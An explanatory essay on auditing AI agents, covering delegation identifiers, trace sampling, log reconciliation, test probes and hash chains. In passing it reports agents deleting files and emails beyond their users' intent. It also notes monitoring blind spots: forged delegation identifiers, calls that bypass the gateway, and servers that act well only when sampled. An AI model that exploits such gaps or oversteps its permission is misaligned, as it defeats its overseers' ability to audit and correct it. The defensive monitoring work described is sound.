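An unbroken trace would settle this case by linking the deletion to Ben's request. But the file server may not store trace identifiers, and the second attempt may have started a new trace. Session identifiers have similar limits, because retries can spread one task over several sessions, and a single identifier can't show that one agent passed part of its authority to another.

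### Recording the authority behind an action

*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) treats the problem as one of delegation. A delegation is a lasting grant of authority from a person or service to an agent. It can cover many traces, since an agent may search three systems in parallel and retry one an hour later. A trace can also contain several delegations, for example when an agent hands a narrower task to a sub-agent.

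Ordinary records provably can't, in general, establish which delegation an action belonged to. Let *R* be the relation that pairs each recorded event with the delegation that authorised it. An investigator wants to know *R*, but ordinary telemetry holds only the events, their attributes and the causal links between them. Two different versions of *R* can therefore fit exactly the same records, and no analysis of those records can show which is true.

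If two delegations each authorised at least one action, there are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to assign *n* events to them, which is 62 for six events and over a million for 20. The example that Mishra and Sharad give alongside the proof doesn't work because the two assignments they contrast are identical, but the proof doesn't depend on the example.

The result is also limited to records where nothing reveals the delegation. In practice, a file name or a separate key for each agent often reveals part of it. The two sub-agents in the example shared a key, which removed one of the best clues.

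Mishra and Sharad's solution is a gateway between agents and their tools. It creates an identifier for each delegation, ties it to a logged-in user, and attaches it to every tool call made under that delegation. If an agent delegates part of the task, the new delegation's record can include its parent. If a tool call arrives without a delegation, the gateway records "unknown" instead of leaving the field blank, so nobody mistakes a gap in the records for an action without a delegation.

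They compared this with three ways of reconstructing delegations afterwards, using simulated activity by 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. Between 60% and 80% of the events had trace identifiers. The table gives the median share of a delegation's events that each method found, followed by the median number of groupings that fitted the records:

| Simulated work | Trace identifiers | Time windows | Both, plus user, agent and tool |
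|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reads in several tools | 6%, 1 grouping | 100%, 169 groupings | 100%, 1,543 groupings |
| Several cooperating agents | 100%, 1 grouping | 100%, 10,856 groupings | 100%, 107,718 groupings |
| Repeated attempts and retries | 4%, 1 grouping | 100%, 130 groupings | 100%, 1,107 groupings |

In two of the three kinds of work, trace identifiers gave a single, definite answer that left out most of the events, because a typical delegation consisted of 35 or 55 pieces with no causal link between them. In the simulation with cooperating agents, trace identifiers worked well because each delegation happened to form one connected trace.

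The 100% scores for the other methods measure only how many of the right events each method found, not how many wrong ones it included, so putting every event in one group would also score 100%. The paper's text and its results table attribute the figure of 10,856 to different methods, so the ranking of the three methods is less certain than the finding that all of them have trouble.

Mishra and Sharad's own method identified every delegation correctly, but they acknowledge that this follows from its design. The gateway supplied both the identifiers and the correct answers, and the result covers only events that passed through it, which included about 80% of tool calls in the simulation. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how badly guesswork performs than of how well the gateway would work in a real company.

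The overhead was small in a separate test with about 70,000 real tool events. Each record grew from 341 to 588 bytes, and the gateway added no more than 0.29 milliseconds to 95% of tool calls. Mishra and Sharad expect more overhead at full scale. They also estimate that answering a typical question about a delegation would take one to three query steps instead of six to fourteen.

With such a gateway, the deletion in the example might have this record:

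```
time                  14:03:12
event_id              e-5512
delegation_id         d-41b
delegation_parent_id  d-41
principal.user_id     user-208
agent.agent_id        file-helper
agent.instance_id     helper-2
tool.name             file-server
action.semantic       delete
resource.id           forecast.xlsx
```

The investigator can look up user-208 and find Ben. The parent delegation, d-41, leads to Ben's original request, and the instance identifier separates the two sub-agents, both copies of "file-helper". But these standard fields don't cover the model, the system prompt, the harness version or the key. To find out why a sub-agent meant to remove duplicates deleted the only copy of a forecast, the investigator would still need the model call, which an optional trace identifier could link to this record.

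The record also doesn't show that Ben wanted the file deleted. If a document in the folder had contained hidden instructions to delete the forecast, the gateway would have recorded the same delegation and the same user. In that case, a company that used the principal field to assign blame would blame Ben for an attack on him.

### Forged identifiers and exposed users

An agent identifier is only as reliable as the program that assigns it. If the file server accepts whatever delegation identifier an agent supplies, a compromised sub-agent working for Ana can label its actions with the identifier of Ben's delegation. Mishra and Sharad want the gateway to issue and check the identifiers, and to treat labels from agents as unverified hints. The gateway can also raise an alarm if one delegation appears under two users. That alarm wouldn't catch an agent that used the identifier of another delegation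 from the same user, so the gateway should check that each identifier is used by the agent instance it was issued to.

Giving each sub-agent its own short-lived key would make this check much easier, and would also have identified Ben's sub-agent in the file server's existing log. Neither measure covers an agent that bypasses the gateway. If a tool on the company's list has no records for a task, the agent may have bypassed the gateway, or it may never have needed the tool.

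As of 2026, Mishra and Sharad's scheme is still a research proposal that has been tested in a small trial. Developers could already store a delegation identifier in an OpenTelemetry attribute, but they would also need rules for who may create identifiers, how a child delegation relates to its parent and what a blank value means. A company would also have to decide whether to trust identifiers issued by another company's gateway.

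The privacy objection applies even when the identifiers are genuine. The gateway attaches a permanent user identifier to every action and can record a file's sensitivity and the address of anyone who received it, though it stores no prompts or documents. A year of these records could show that an employee used an agent to read the grievance policy, open some payslips and send a message to an outside lawyer.

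A company could reduce the exposure by giving outside services only a new random identifier for each task and keeping the list that links those identifiers to people under separate control. Removing the link completely would make the record less effective against the people it is most needed to catch. Mishra and Sharad describe an insider who reads ten sensitive documents, each under a separate delegation, and shares the results under an eleventh. Each delegation looks minor unless the user identifier connects it to the others.

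## What sampling keeps and loses

A company can record every model call, along with the model, agent and user involved, and then discard most of the records. Many tracing systems keep only a sample of traces because storing them all is expensive. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* calls a trace "sampled" if the system keeps it, though engineers sometimes use the word for discarded traces.

### Google's one trace in 1,024

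Google's Dapper helped to establish the practice. One web search could involve thousands of machines, and engineers wanted to know which of them had made it slow. In *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure*, Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues (2010) measured how tracing itself affected a web search cluster:

| Share of requests traced | Change in average response time | Change in throughput |
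|---|---|---|
| All | +16.3% | −1.48% |
| 1 in 2 | +9.4% | −0.73% |
| 1 in 4 | +6.4% | −0.30% |
| 1 in 8 | +4.1% | −0.23% |
| 1 in 16 | +2.1% | −0.08% |
| 1 in 1,024 | −0.2% | −0.06% |

When Dapper traced only 1 request in 16, the slowdown from tracing was within the 2.5% margin of error for response times. The first production version kept 1 trace in 1,024. Sigelman and colleagues argue that a busy service loses little at this rate, because a notable pattern that occurs once will occur thousands of times. For quieter services, they were introducing adaptive sampling, which aims for a fixed number of traces per second instead of a fixed share of requests.

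Sampling works well for slow searches, because a fault that slows many searches appears in many traces, and an engineer can learn about it from any of them. But someone investigating why an agent deleted a file needs the trace of that particular deletion.

Google's original reason for sampling is also weaker for model calls. Dapper took about 0.2 microseconds to create and close a span, and writing the logs to disk took longer. That delay matters in a search engine, but hardly at all when a model takes several seconds to respond. Storage is the larger problem for AI products. Dapper stored no request content by default, and its spans averaged 426 bytes. The text of a model call with 25,000 tokens is about 100 KB, over 200 times as much.

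### The chance of keeping a rare event

Dapper decided whether to trace a request when the request arrived, which is known as head sampling. Suppose a system keeps each trace with probability *p*, and a certain behaviour occurs in *n* traces. The system misses any one of them with probability 1 − *p*. If the decisions are independent, it misses all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of keeping at least one is therefore:

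1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a sampling rate of *p* = 0.2%, the chance of capturing at least one of 100 occurrences is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%. A 95% chance requires (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* is ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.998, or about 1,500 occurrences.

| Share of traces kept | Chance of keeping at least one of 10 | Chance of keeping at least one of 100 | Occurrences needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 2,995 |
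| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 1,497 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 299 |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 5 |

At Google's sampling rate of 1 in 1,024, a pattern has to occur about 3,070 times before the sampler has a 95% chance of keeping at least one example. If a service handles 10,000 requests a second and one in a thousand shows the pattern, that takes about five minutes. If an agent switches off a security setting three times a year, the same sampler has a 0.3% chance of keeping an example in a given year.

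In the formula, *n* is the number of traces, not calls. If an agent makes 100 harmful calls in one run and the system keeps or discards whole runs, *n* is 1, and the chance of keeping any of those calls at *p* = 0.2% is 0.2%. It would be about 18% if the system sampled each call independently.

Sampling can discard the record of the one run an investigator needs, and no other run will do. *Mint* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that over 30 days in early 2024, about 27% of the traces that engineers at Alibaba looked up were missing because sampling had discarded them. In one case, analysts on 25 March needed traces of certain requests from 21 March, which nobody could have known to keep at the time.

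### Head sampling in AI products

An agent's run can be a single trace, so head sampling keeps either all of it or none. Sentry, which sells error-tracking software, warns that a 10% sampling rate hides 90% of agent failures. It suggests keeping every trace that includes an agent run and sampling the rest.

A sampling rule that looks for model calls often fails in web applications because the sampler runs on the root span, an ordinary web request, before the first model call exists. Sentry advises developers to list the web addresses that lead to AI calls and keep every request to them. Developers have to update this list as they add features, since requests to an unlisted address would be sampled at the ordinary rate, regardless of what the agent did.

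### Keeping linked calls together

Suppose an agent's mistake involves four linked calls. If the system samples each call independently at 25%, it keeps all four with probability 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%. If it samples whole traces at 25%, it keeps all four 25% of the time. Independent sampling is even less likely to keep a longer trace complete. In a run of 64 spans, like the representative one in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, keeping each span with 90% probability would leave a complete trace only about 0.1% of the time.

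Independent sampling has the advantage of keeping at least one of the four calls 68% of the time. A single call would be enough to show that an agent restarted a server, but probably not why.

To keep traces whole, programs on different machines have to make the same choice without consulting each other. They can do this by basing the choice on the trace ID, which they all share. Under the rule in OpenTelemetry's *TraceState*, each program treats the last 14 hexadecimal digits of the trace ID as a random number *r* between 0 and 2⁵⁶ − 1. It also calculates a threshold from its sampling rate:

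*th* = (1 − *p*) × 2⁵⁶

The program keeps the span if *r* ≥ *th*. A share *p* of the possible values of *r* meets this condition, so the program keeps that share of traces.

The example trace ID from the W3C standard ends in `48eb211c80319c`, which is about 28.5% of the way through the range of possible values. A program that keeps 50% of traces drops this one because its threshold is halfway through the range, but a program that keeps 75% has its threshold a quarter of the way through, so it keeps the trace. Any trace that a program keeps at one rate, it would also keep at every higher rate.

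OpenTelemetry gives the example of a website whose front end keeps every trace, while a storage service keeps 1 in 10 and a busy cache keeps 1 in 1,000. With the threshold rule, 1 trace in 1,000 is complete, compared with 1 in 10,000 if each service chose independently. An AI product could have the same rates if its harness kept every trace, its gateway kept 1 in 10 and a tool server kept 1 in 1,000.

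The rule also helps explain gaps. If the harness recorded a call and the gateway didn't, an investigator who knows the gateway's sampling rate can work out whether the gateway should have kept that trace. If it should have, sampling doesn't explain the gap, and the call may have bypassed the gateway.

Programs can also pass on an explicit random value instead of using the trace ID, which lets them keep or drop related traces together. The attack on an Amazon Bedrock agent in October 2025 began in one session and did its damage in a later one. If each session's trace were sampled independently at a 10% rate, both would be kept 1% of the time. If the memory system had stored the first session's random value with the note from that session, and the later session had reused it, both would be kept 10% of the time.

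OpenTelemetry still marks the threshold rule as "Development". Its older sampler could keep a trace in one programming language and drop the same trace in another, so OpenTelemetry recommended using it only for root spans. A company that mixes old and new software can therefore get broken traces even if every program uses the same sampling rate.

### Estimating totals from a sample

A sample can still give good estimates of common events. If *p* is the probability of keeping a trace, each kept trace stands for 1/*p* traces, so a trace kept at 1% counts as 100. If 40 kept traces include a call to a certain tool, the estimated total is 4,000. The typical error is √(*N*(1 − *p*)/*p*), where *N* is the true total, or about 630 here. Analysts need *p* for this calculation, so Dapper stored it with each trace, and OpenTelemetry stores the threshold, from which they can calculate it.

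Weighting can't recover an event that the sample missed. Suppose an agent leaks a password in three traces and the system keeps a random 1% of traces. The system has a 97% chance of keeping none of the three, which gives an estimate of zero. Otherwise it almost certainly keeps one, which gives an estimate of 100. Over many repetitions the estimates would average three, but no single estimate would be close. When the sample misses all three traces, it also loses the record of which password leaked and how.

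Finding no leaks in a sample isn't strong evidence that none occurred. Even if a leak had occurred 298 times, a 1% sample would miss every case about 5% of the time.

The weights work only for traces that the system kept at random. Suppose a log contains every trace with an error and 5% of the others. Each trace with an error should count once and each of the others 20 times. An analyst who doesn't know why the system kept each trace may weight them all equally and greatly overestimate how often errors occur.

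### Tail sampling and long agent runs

Tail sampling decides whether to keep a trace after its spans arrive. A collector, the server that receives the spans, groups them by trace ID, holds them for a set time, and then applies rules to the whole group, such as keeping any trace that contains an error. pkg.go.dev's *Tail Sampling Processor* (2026), the documentation for OpenTelemetry's version, lists rules based on duration, error status, number of spans and almost any attribute.

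The collector has to hold everything while it waits. The memory it needs is roughly the rate of calls multiplied by the waiting time and the size of each call. For a product that makes 50 model calls a second, with 100 KB of text each and a wait of 600 seconds, that is:

50 × 600 × 100 KB = 3 GB

Waiting an hour would require 18 GB. All the spans of a trace must also reach the same collector, so a company with several collectors needs another layer of servers to route the traffic.

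OpenTelemetry's collector waits 30 seconds by default. That is long enough for most web requests, but for an agent that works for ten minutes it means a decision based on the first 5% of the run. What happens to spans that arrive after the decision depends on what the collector still remembers:

| What the collector remembers | What it does with late spans |
|---|---|
| The trace is still in its main buffer | Applies the earlier decision, whatever the late spans contain |
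| Nothing, because newer traces have filled the buffer | Treats them as a new trace, waits again and makes a new decision |
| The trace ID is in an optional cache of past decisions | Applies the earlier decision |

Suppose an agent works normally for nine minutes and then deletes the wrong folder. If the collector decided to drop the trace after 30 seconds and still has that decision stored, it also drops the record of the deletion. If the decision is no longer stored and the deletion caused an error, the collector may keep only the end of the run. Those last spans refer to parents that the collector has dropped, so they look much like the orphaned spans left by a crash.

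Heavy traffic causes further losses. The collector holds up to 50,000 traces by default. When it is full, each new trace replaces the oldest, even if the collector hasn't yet decided whether to keep that older trace. Administrators can also set a maximum trace size, and the collector immediately drops any trace over that size. Long agent runs are the most likely to exceed the limit.

Elastic, a company that sells search and monitoring software, has contributed code that holds waiting traces on disk instead of in memory. The code also lets the collector keep a trace as soon as one span matches a rule, without waiting for the rest. In a 16-minute test with a demonstration online shop and a five-minute wait, these changes reduced the main part of the collector's memory use from 699 to 242 MiB but almost doubled its processor use. The shop's spans were probably far smaller than model calls with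 full text, so the results may not carry over to agents. But 18 GB is little disk space, so an hour's wait is practical.

### Harmful calls that succeed

A typical tail sampler keeps every trace with an error, every unusually slow one and a small random share of the rest. *The OpenTelemetry Tail Sampler That Dropped Exactly the LLM Spans* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, explains why this policy suits language models badly. In its example, a model's answer ruined a customer relationship, but the sampler treated the call as uneventful because it had returned successfully. CNCF's engineers likewise found that their agents tend to loop or produce plausible but subtly wrong output instead of crashing.

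Suppose a product handles 100,000 agent runs a day, and 2,000 of them are slow or contain errors. Twenty runs do something harmful, but only two of those are among the 2,000. A sampler that keeps all 2,000 and a random 1% of the rest will keep about 2,980 runs, including an average of 2.2 of the 20 harmful ones. Most of the runs it keeps will be slow or contain errors but do no harm.

Duration is a particularly poor basis for choosing which agent runs to keep. A five-second limit designed for web pages would match nearly every run, while a one-hour limit would match very few, and a run's length has little to do with whether the agent followed the user's instructions. A rule that looked for errors would also have missed OpenClaw's deletions in Summer Yue's inbox, because the deletions succeeded.

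Better rules select traces by what the agent did. A sampler could keep every trace in which an agent deletes files, sends messages or spends money. CNCF's engineers flag sessions that cost far more than the agent's recent average and watch for identical tool calls in a row.

Another approach favours traces with an unusual path, or sequence of operations. In a test system for train tickets, *Gleaner* (2026) found that 24.3% of the paths accounted for 82.3% of the traces, so a random sample contains mostly near-duplicates and misses many rare paths. The method may be less useful for agents because they choose their own steps, so a large share of their runs could be unusual. An agent that deletes emails without permission may also follow the same path as one that has permission, and only the text of the calls would show the difference.

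### Collecting a trace after the event

With retroactive sampling, a system records every trace but sends a trace to central storage only if something goes wrong. *The Benefit of Hindsight* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) compares its system, Hindsight, to a dashboard camera that saves its recent footage after a jolt.

In Hindsight, each machine writes its spans to a fixed area of its memory and overwrites old traces when space runs short. When a program detects a symptom, such as an error or a long delay, it fires a trigger with the trace ID. Every request leaves "breadcrumbs", the addresses of the machines it visited. Hindsight follows them to collect each machine's part of the trace before the machine overwrites it.

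Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated system of 93 services based on Alibaba's traffic. They marked a random 1% of requests as the ones worth keeping, and counted how many complete traces each method captured:

| Method | Marked traces captured | Loss of peak throughput | Peak network traffic for tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head sampling at 1% | About 1% | Negligible | 1.4 MB/s |
| Tail sampling | About 100% at 1,000 requests a second, 71% at 2,000 and 28% at 3,000 | 14% | 78 MB/s |
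| Hindsight | 99–100% at every load tested, up to 14,000 requests a second | Under 3.5% | 2.6 MB/s |

Tail sampling did worse under load because the programs couldn't send their spans fast enough and began to drop them. Most of the traces it kept at peak load were incomplete. When the researchers made the programs wait for the collector instead, more traces survived, but peak throughput fell by 42%.

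The experiment assumed perfect detection of the requests that mattered, so Hindsight's 99% capture rate is the share of traces it saves after a trigger, not the share of problems it would detect. If a monitor detects only 60% of harmful runs, Hindsight can save traces from at most that 60%.

The trigger also has to fire quickly. With its default 1 GB of memory per machine, Hindsight could retrieve traces up to about a minute old in these tests. A single machine that handled 50 model calls a second at 100 KB each would fill that memory in 200 seconds. That is enough time for an automatic monitor to read a response and raise an alarm, but if a customer complains the next morning, the trace will be gone. A larger memory or a disk would extend the period, but a trace is incomplete once any part of it is overwritten, so the machine with the least room sets the limit.

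Hindsight can collect related traces with the same trigger, unlike a tail sampler that judges each trace separately. In one test, a slow request made it save the traces of the ten requests that had just passed through the same queue, including the one that had caused the delay. A similar trigger could help when agents communicate through a shared file. If one agent acted on a false note, the harness could save the traces of agents that had recently written to the file.

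### Keeping a little of every trace

The other approach is to compress the traces enough to keep part of every one. Mint, which Huang and colleagues built with Alibaba, relies on the repetition in ordinary traces. For example, thousands of customers may look up products with the same database query, in which only the product number changes. Mint separates the repeated part from the parts that vary and stores the repeated part once, as a pattern.

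Mint records which patterns every trace followed in a Bloom filter, a compact structure that can test whether a trace ID belongs to a set. The filter sometimes reports an ID that isn't in the set, but it never misses one that is. Mint keeps the varying details only for traces that have abnormal values or rare paths, or that a conventional sampler selects.

When Mint kept full details for 5% of requests, it needed on average 2.7% of the storage and 4.2% of the network traffic of complete tracing. In load tests on one of Alibaba's production systems, it increased processor use by 0.86% and response times by 0.21%. Over 14 days of real lookups at Alibaba, Mint returned at least an approximate trace every time. In tests with 56 deliberate faults, three automatic fault-finding methods averaged about 50% accuracy with Mint's traces, up from about 25% with traces from other systems that stored the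 same amount of data.

Mint would probably be less effective for prompts and responses. A system prompt that every call repeats would compress well, but a user's message or a model's summary is mostly new text. For a trace outside the sample, Mint replaces variable text with a placeholder, so the wording of a compaction summary would be lost. It also puts numbers into broad ranges. With the default settings, a 5,000-token call would be recorded only as having between 2,187 and 6,561 tokens, a range too wide to check against a bill.

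*Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025) proposes selecting individual spans instead of whole traces. This differs from sampling spans at random, which breaks the links between calls. A system for AI products could keep the outline of every trace but store the text of only selected spans.

### Sampling for storage and sampling for review

Storage and review need separate sampling decisions because only the choice not to store a trace is irreversible. A company that doesn't review a trace today can still read it next month if it kept a copy.

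Suppose two companies each have 10,000 agent runs, five of which share the same harmful behaviour. One company stores every run and reviews a random 10%. The other stores only a random 10% and reviews all of it. Both have a 41% chance of reading at least one harmful run (1 − 0.9⁵). If the first company recognises one, it can search its stored runs for the others, but the second has no unread runs left to search. If a customer reports a problem with a run, the first company is certain to have the trace, while the second has a 10% chance of having it.

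CNCF's engineers decide what to record separately from what to review. Their system traces every session and, after removing sensitive data, writes each tool call to a log that programs can add to but not edit. Automated checks then select sessions for review.

A monitor can favour risky runs, but it should also review some at random, because otherwise the company can't estimate how many harmful runs its selection rule misses. Suppose a simple rule flags 500 of 10,000 runs, and the monitor reads all 500 plus a random 1% of the other 9,500. If 2 of those 95 runs are harmful, the estimate is 200 harmful runs among the 9,500. The typical error is about 140, so the estimate is rough, but it is a strong sign that the rule misses many harmful runs.

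The random choice should also be hard to predict. A tool server that receives the trace ID can work out whether a system with a known sampling rate will keep the trace. The recording flag in the `traceparent` header can also indicate this, and a malicious server could behave well whenever the flag was set. To prevent this, the monitor can choose which traces to keep after the run has finished, using a random value that it never sends to other programs.

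### A small record of every call

Text takes up far more space than the fact that a call took place. The table shows the cost for the product with 50 calls a second, at 100 KB of text each. It assumes a 500-byte record for each call, 30 days of storage and the $0.50 per GiB a month that Huang and colleagues use for Alibaba:

| What the company keeps | Data stored | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| The full text of every call | 13 TB | About $6,000 |
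| The full text of 5% of calls | 650 GB | About $300 |
| A small record of every call, and the full text of 5% | 710 GB | About $330 |

Adding the small records to a 5% sample costs only about $30 a month and gives the company exact totals instead of estimates for its recorded calls and their tokens.

Storing even the full text would add only about 0.2% to the cost of the calls themselves. The product would use about 3.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, which would cost $3.2 million at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, makes a similar argument for keeping every AI trace. It says the volume can't grow without limit because each AI span corresponds to a call the customer has already paid for. But Honeycomb earns money from customers' data, and monitoring services may charge much more than the price of raw storage.

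Agent runs also contain a lot of repeated text. In the earlier example of an agent whose hundred calls carried about five million tokens, only about 100,000 were distinct. A harness could store each piece of text once and record each call as an ordered list of hashes that identify its pieces. This would reduce the stored text by about 98%, and an investigator could still rebuild each prompt exactly.

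A company that can't keep the text of every call has to choose which calls to keep in full. Good candidates are calls that led to lasting actions, along with compactions, memory notes and the task descriptions that sub-agents receive. A random sample of all traffic, including chat titles, would help reveal unexpected problems. OpenTelemetry suggests keeping the remaining data available in low-cost storage until its deletion date.

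Sampling should keep or discard whole traces where possible. If an alarm about a restarted server saves only the text of the call that requested the restart, the investigator won't see the earlier summary that left out the user's instruction. The order of the sampling rules can also matter. Honeycomb's sampling tool, Refinery, checks its rules from top to bottom, and Honeycomb tells customers to put the rule that keeps AI traces first. An earlier rule that keeps 1% of successful requests could discard most of the AI traces before Refinery reached the rule meant to keep them.

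## Testing whether the record is complete

A company that tries to record every model call can't tell from the log alone whether any calls are missing. It has to check the log against other evidence, such as another system's count or a test call it knows it sent.

Testing for completeness requires a precise claim. Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a checkable claim has to name the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes those records. "We log every model call" leaves out most of this. A more testable claim would be that every call the support assistant made in March has a record in the central log, to be checked against the gateway's own log.

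A single call that appears only in the gateway's log would contradict the claim that the record is complete. To support the claim, the company must show that there are no such calls and that every call went through the gateway. If the gateway's log for one day has disappeared and the other days match, the claim is what Zhao calls "undecidable".

### Matching two lists of calls

Reconciliation means comparing the log with an independent count. That count can come from a gateway, from the provider's usage report or, for a model that the company runs itself, from the inference server (the program that runs the model). It shouldn't come from the code that writes the log, since a call that this code skipped would be missing from both. To check one day against a gateway, an engineer could take these steps:

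1. Fix the scope, including the time zone and whether retries and failed requests count. A call that starts just before midnight and ends just after it may fall on different days in the two lists.
2. Remove duplicates from each list.
3. Match the records one to one, using the provider's response ID where both lists have it.
4. Examine what is left over in both lists. A call that only the gateway recorded is missing from the log. A call that only the application recorded either bypassed the gateway or never left the application.
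5. Group the leftovers by key, model, program version and time. If they all come from one program, it probably lacks instrumentation. If they all fall within the same minute, a crash or a full buffer is more likely.

Comparing record counts can overstate a log's coverage. Suppose the log has 9,700 records for the day and the gateway has 10,000, a ratio of 97%. If 200 of the log's records are duplicates and 100 are calls that went straight to the provider, only 9,400 calls appear in both lists, so the log lacks 600 of the gateway's calls. It covers 9,500 of the 10,100 known calls, or 94%.

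Some calls may be missing from both the log and the gateway's records. Suppose 9,400 calls appear in both, 600 only in the gateway's records, and 100 only in the log. If the two systems missed calls independently, about 600 × 100 ÷ 9,400, or six, would be missing from both. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The estimate is unreliable here because a script with its own key and no instrumentation bypasses both systems. If the provider's report shows 10,250 calls, the actual number missing from both is 150, and the log's coverage is 93%.

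Provider reports often give only totals for each key, model and hour, so comparing them with the log may show how many calls are missing without identifying them. Totals can also match by accident when duplicates offset missing calls. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill that includes one genuine receipt twice and omits another. Every receipt on the bill is valid and the sum is correct, but one call is missing. Similarly, a log with 65 duplicates and 65 missing calls would pass a comparison of totals.

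### Twenty answers or a thousand titles

Comparing tokens instead of calls can hide a large gap. Take 1,000 conversations, each with four answers of 500 tokens and one title of 10 tokens. The product makes 5,000 calls and generates 2,010,000 tokens. Here are two ways to lose 10,000 of those tokens:

| What the log omits | Tokens recorded | Calls recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Every title | 99.5% | 80% |
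| Twenty answers | 99.5% | 99.6% |

A check that accepted a 1% difference in tokens would pass both logs. The first log is missing a whole type of call, probably because nobody instrumented the code that makes it. Losing the calls that generate titles is harmless, but calls that choose a model or approve an action also produce very short outputs and could go missing just as easily.

Counting calls, by contrast, can hide the loss of a large call. One lost compaction with 100,000 input tokens is a tiny share of the day's calls, but it may be the call an investigator most needs. The safest approach is to compare both calls and tokens, separately for each type of call. In the first row, this gives 100% coverage for answers and 0% for titles, which makes the cause obvious.

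### Sending test calls

A probe is a test call that contains a unique phrase. An engineer sends it through the product and later searches the log for the phrase. Unlike reconciliation, this works without a second list and can also test whether the record has the full text, the right model and the right parent.

The formula for sampling rare events applies here too. If the log loses a share *q* of calls at random, all *n* probes arrive with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on *q* of about 3/*n*. If 300 probes all arrive, the loss rate could still be as high as 1%. Claiming 99.9% coverage requires about 3,000 probes with no losses. If one goes missing, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the same claim requires over 4,700 probes. At 100 tokens per probe and the price of $1 per million tokens assumed earlier, 3,000 probes would cost 30 cents.

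The limit applies only to traffic that resembles the probes. If an engineer divides 3,000 probes equally among ten paths, the limit for each path, with 300 probes, is 1%. Short probes won't detect a recorder that cuts off long prompts, and probes from a special test account may follow different sampling rules from ordinary traffic. Some probes should therefore stream their answers, start sub-agents or trigger a compaction.

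Losses are also more likely when something breaks, so a test under normal conditions can be misleading. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested the record kept by Oathpost, a system that decides whether an agent's tool calls may run. Oathpost writes each decision to a database before it answers, and returns an error if the write fails. In 70 runs covering 13 kinds of fault, Shaw crashed, froze, slowed down or disconnected parts of the system while a separate checker kept its own list of all 155,946 requests. Every decision that a client received was in the record.

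Shaw then deliberately weakened the system by letting the database report a write as finished before it reached the disk. The checker found losses in all five of these runs, totaling seven decisions. This control matters because a checker that never finds a loss might be unable to detect one.

The main result is less certain than the number of requests suggests. A crash tends to lose several neighbouring records, so runs are a better unit of evidence than requests, and there were only five runs for each kind of fault. A fault that lost records in 45% of runs would still produce five runs with no lost records about 5% of the time. Shaw tested records of tool-call decisions rather than model calls, although a harness could follow the same rule for both.

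Probes can test only the paths that engineers know about. If a forgotten script makes 2% of the company's calls and logs none of them, the log will lack that 2% even if all 3,000 probes sent through other paths appear in it.

### Listing everything that can call a model

The company can look for unlisted paths by making an inventory of whatever is able to call a model. Three lists cover most of it:

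- **Keys and logins.** Each provider's account page should list the keys it has issued. Some cloud services accept a program's general cloud login instead of a separate key, so the company has to check those permissions too. Invoices and expense claims can reveal accounts that employees opened themselves.
- **Services.** These include scheduled jobs, test systems, and bought software with built-in AI features, as well as the main product.
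- **Processes.** Operating-system records show which programs connect to AI providers. A model that runs on the same machine needs no such connection, so the search should also cover inference servers and large model files.

Each entry needs an owner, the point where its calls should enter the record, and the date of its last successful probe. An entry with no owner or no recent probe is a good place to start looking for missing calls.

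An inventory goes out of date as soon as someone creates a new key, so the company also has to block whatever isn't on it. It can keep provider keys only in the gateway, revoke any others and set the firewall to reject direct connections to AI providers. The rejected attempts are useful evidence because each comes from a program missing from the inventory. Sudden blocking can break a product that customers depend on, so it makes sense to start with alerts and block after a few weeks.

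Outside tool servers and providers may make model calls on their own systems. The inventory can only record that these calls may exist and that the company cannot count them.

### What a hash chain detects

Many products offer a tamper-evident log as proof that their record is trustworthy. These logs usually use the hash chain described earlier, which exposes changes to existing entries. A small example with a toy hash shows why the chain doesn't reveal every missing entry.

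Suppose the log stores only each call's token count. To get an entry's hash, multiply the previous hash by 7, add the token count and keep the last three digits, starting from zero. Three calls with 500, 320 and 10 tokens give:

- Call 1: 7 × 0 + 500 = 500, so the hash is 500
- Call 2: 7 × 500 + 320 = 3,820, so the hash is 820
- Call 3: 7 × 820 + 10 = 5,750, so the hash is 750

An auditor repeats the sums and compares the results with the stored hashes:

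| What happened | Stored hashes | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing went wrong | 500, 820, 750 | Everything matches |
| Someone changed call 2 to 20 tokens | 500, 820, 750 | Call 2 should have the hash 520 |
| Someone deleted call 2 | 500, 750 | The last entry should have the hash 510 |
| The harness never wrote call 2 | 500, 510 | Everything matches |
| The log lost call 3 | 500, 820 | Everything matches |

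In the fourth row, the harness computed the chain without call 2, so every link is correct. The fifth row shows the failure in Shaw's weakened system, where the database lost its newest entries and every chain still passed verification. Real logs use a much stronger hash, such as SHA-256, but that would not reveal the missing entries in either case.

Someone who can rewrite the whole log can also delete call 2 and recompute the later hashes, which turns the third row into the fourth. Exposing the deletion requires an outside party to hold a copy of the original final hash, 750. Zhao therefore wants auditors to check a chain against a checkpoint held by another party, and to test completeness separately, against a record the agent doesn't write.

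*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for tamper-evident agent logs, lists completeness as something the design doesn't attempt. The design protects the events that reach the recorder but can't ensure that all of them do. Most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). Storage that accepts new entries but no edits would prevent this, but it would still contain only what programs send to it.

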